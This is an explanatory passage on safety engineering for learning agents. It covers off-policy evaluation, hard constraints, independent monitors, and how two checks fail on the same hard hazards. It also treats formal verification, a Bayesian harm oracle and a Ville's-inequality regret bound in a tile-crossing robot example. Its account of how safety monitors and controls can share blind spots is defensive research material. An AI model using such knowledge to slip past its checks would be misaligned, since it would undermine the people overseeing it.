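High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses logs that include rewards, so it doesn't need a model of the demonstrator. A common method reweights each logged attempt by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make the same choices. This is difficult when the new policy differs over many steps from the one that produced the logs. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one took half the time, only about one logged attempt in a million will match the new policy for 20 steps. The logs also contain no data on the harm from an accident that never happened. But where a hospital can record the outcomes it cares about, this approach needs neither the reward prior nor β.

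A hard constraint requires even less knowledge of the reward. In the tile-crossing task, forbidding red tiles forces the robot to take the detour, whatever the penalty for crossing them. The robot loses 2 points if red tiles are harmless, but no error in the posterior can make it cross them. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems and keeping safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. A lifting robot could have a force limiter and a brake that work whatever action its policy selects. However, designers can forbid only the hazards they have thought of. The reward posterior can help by showing which features have very uncertain weights.

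Combining such protections reduces risk, but multiplying their error rates can greatly overstate the reduction. Suppose that 2% of hazards are hard to recognise, and that each of two checks independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each check then misses 1% of hazards. If their errors were independent across all hazards, both would miss the same hazard one time in 10,000. But both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is one in 200 of all hazards. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

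Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. In a reward-posterior bound, the Markov decision process serves as the world model and the regret limit as the specification, but the limit depends on an inferred reward and the certificate is statistical. A proof would remove the sampling error but would still require an accurate model because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world.

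*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the methods for uncertain rewards. It starts with a given safety specification and a posterior over hypotheses about the world. To decide whether to block an action, it bounds the probability of violating the specification using a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic about harm. Unlike a value-at-risk bound, which discards a fixed share of the posterior, this approach discards a hypothesis only when it has become implausible.

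Ville's inequality gives a simple version of the idea for rewards. The robot keeps every reward whose posterior probability is more than δ times its prior probability, and reports the policy's largest regret among them. If the human model is right, the chance that the true reward ever drops out of the set is at most δ, however often the robot checks. This holds for every possible true reward, including those with a low prior probability.

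In the example with one misstep, a red-tile cost of 20 fell from a prior probability of 0.105 to a posterior probability of 0.030 when the designer assumed the correct β of 0.1. The ratio of posterior to prior is 0.29, far above δ = 0.05, so the robot would keep that cost in the set and report a maximum regret of 36 for the shortcut, compared with a value-at-risk of only 2 at the 0.95 level. Removing the cost of 20 would take three missteps in a row, which a demonstrator with that cost would make only 0.2% of the time. This protection makes the robot much more cautious and still relies on the human model. If the designer assumed a β of 0.2, a single misstep would reduce the ratio to about 0.05, the threshold at which the robot discards the true reward.
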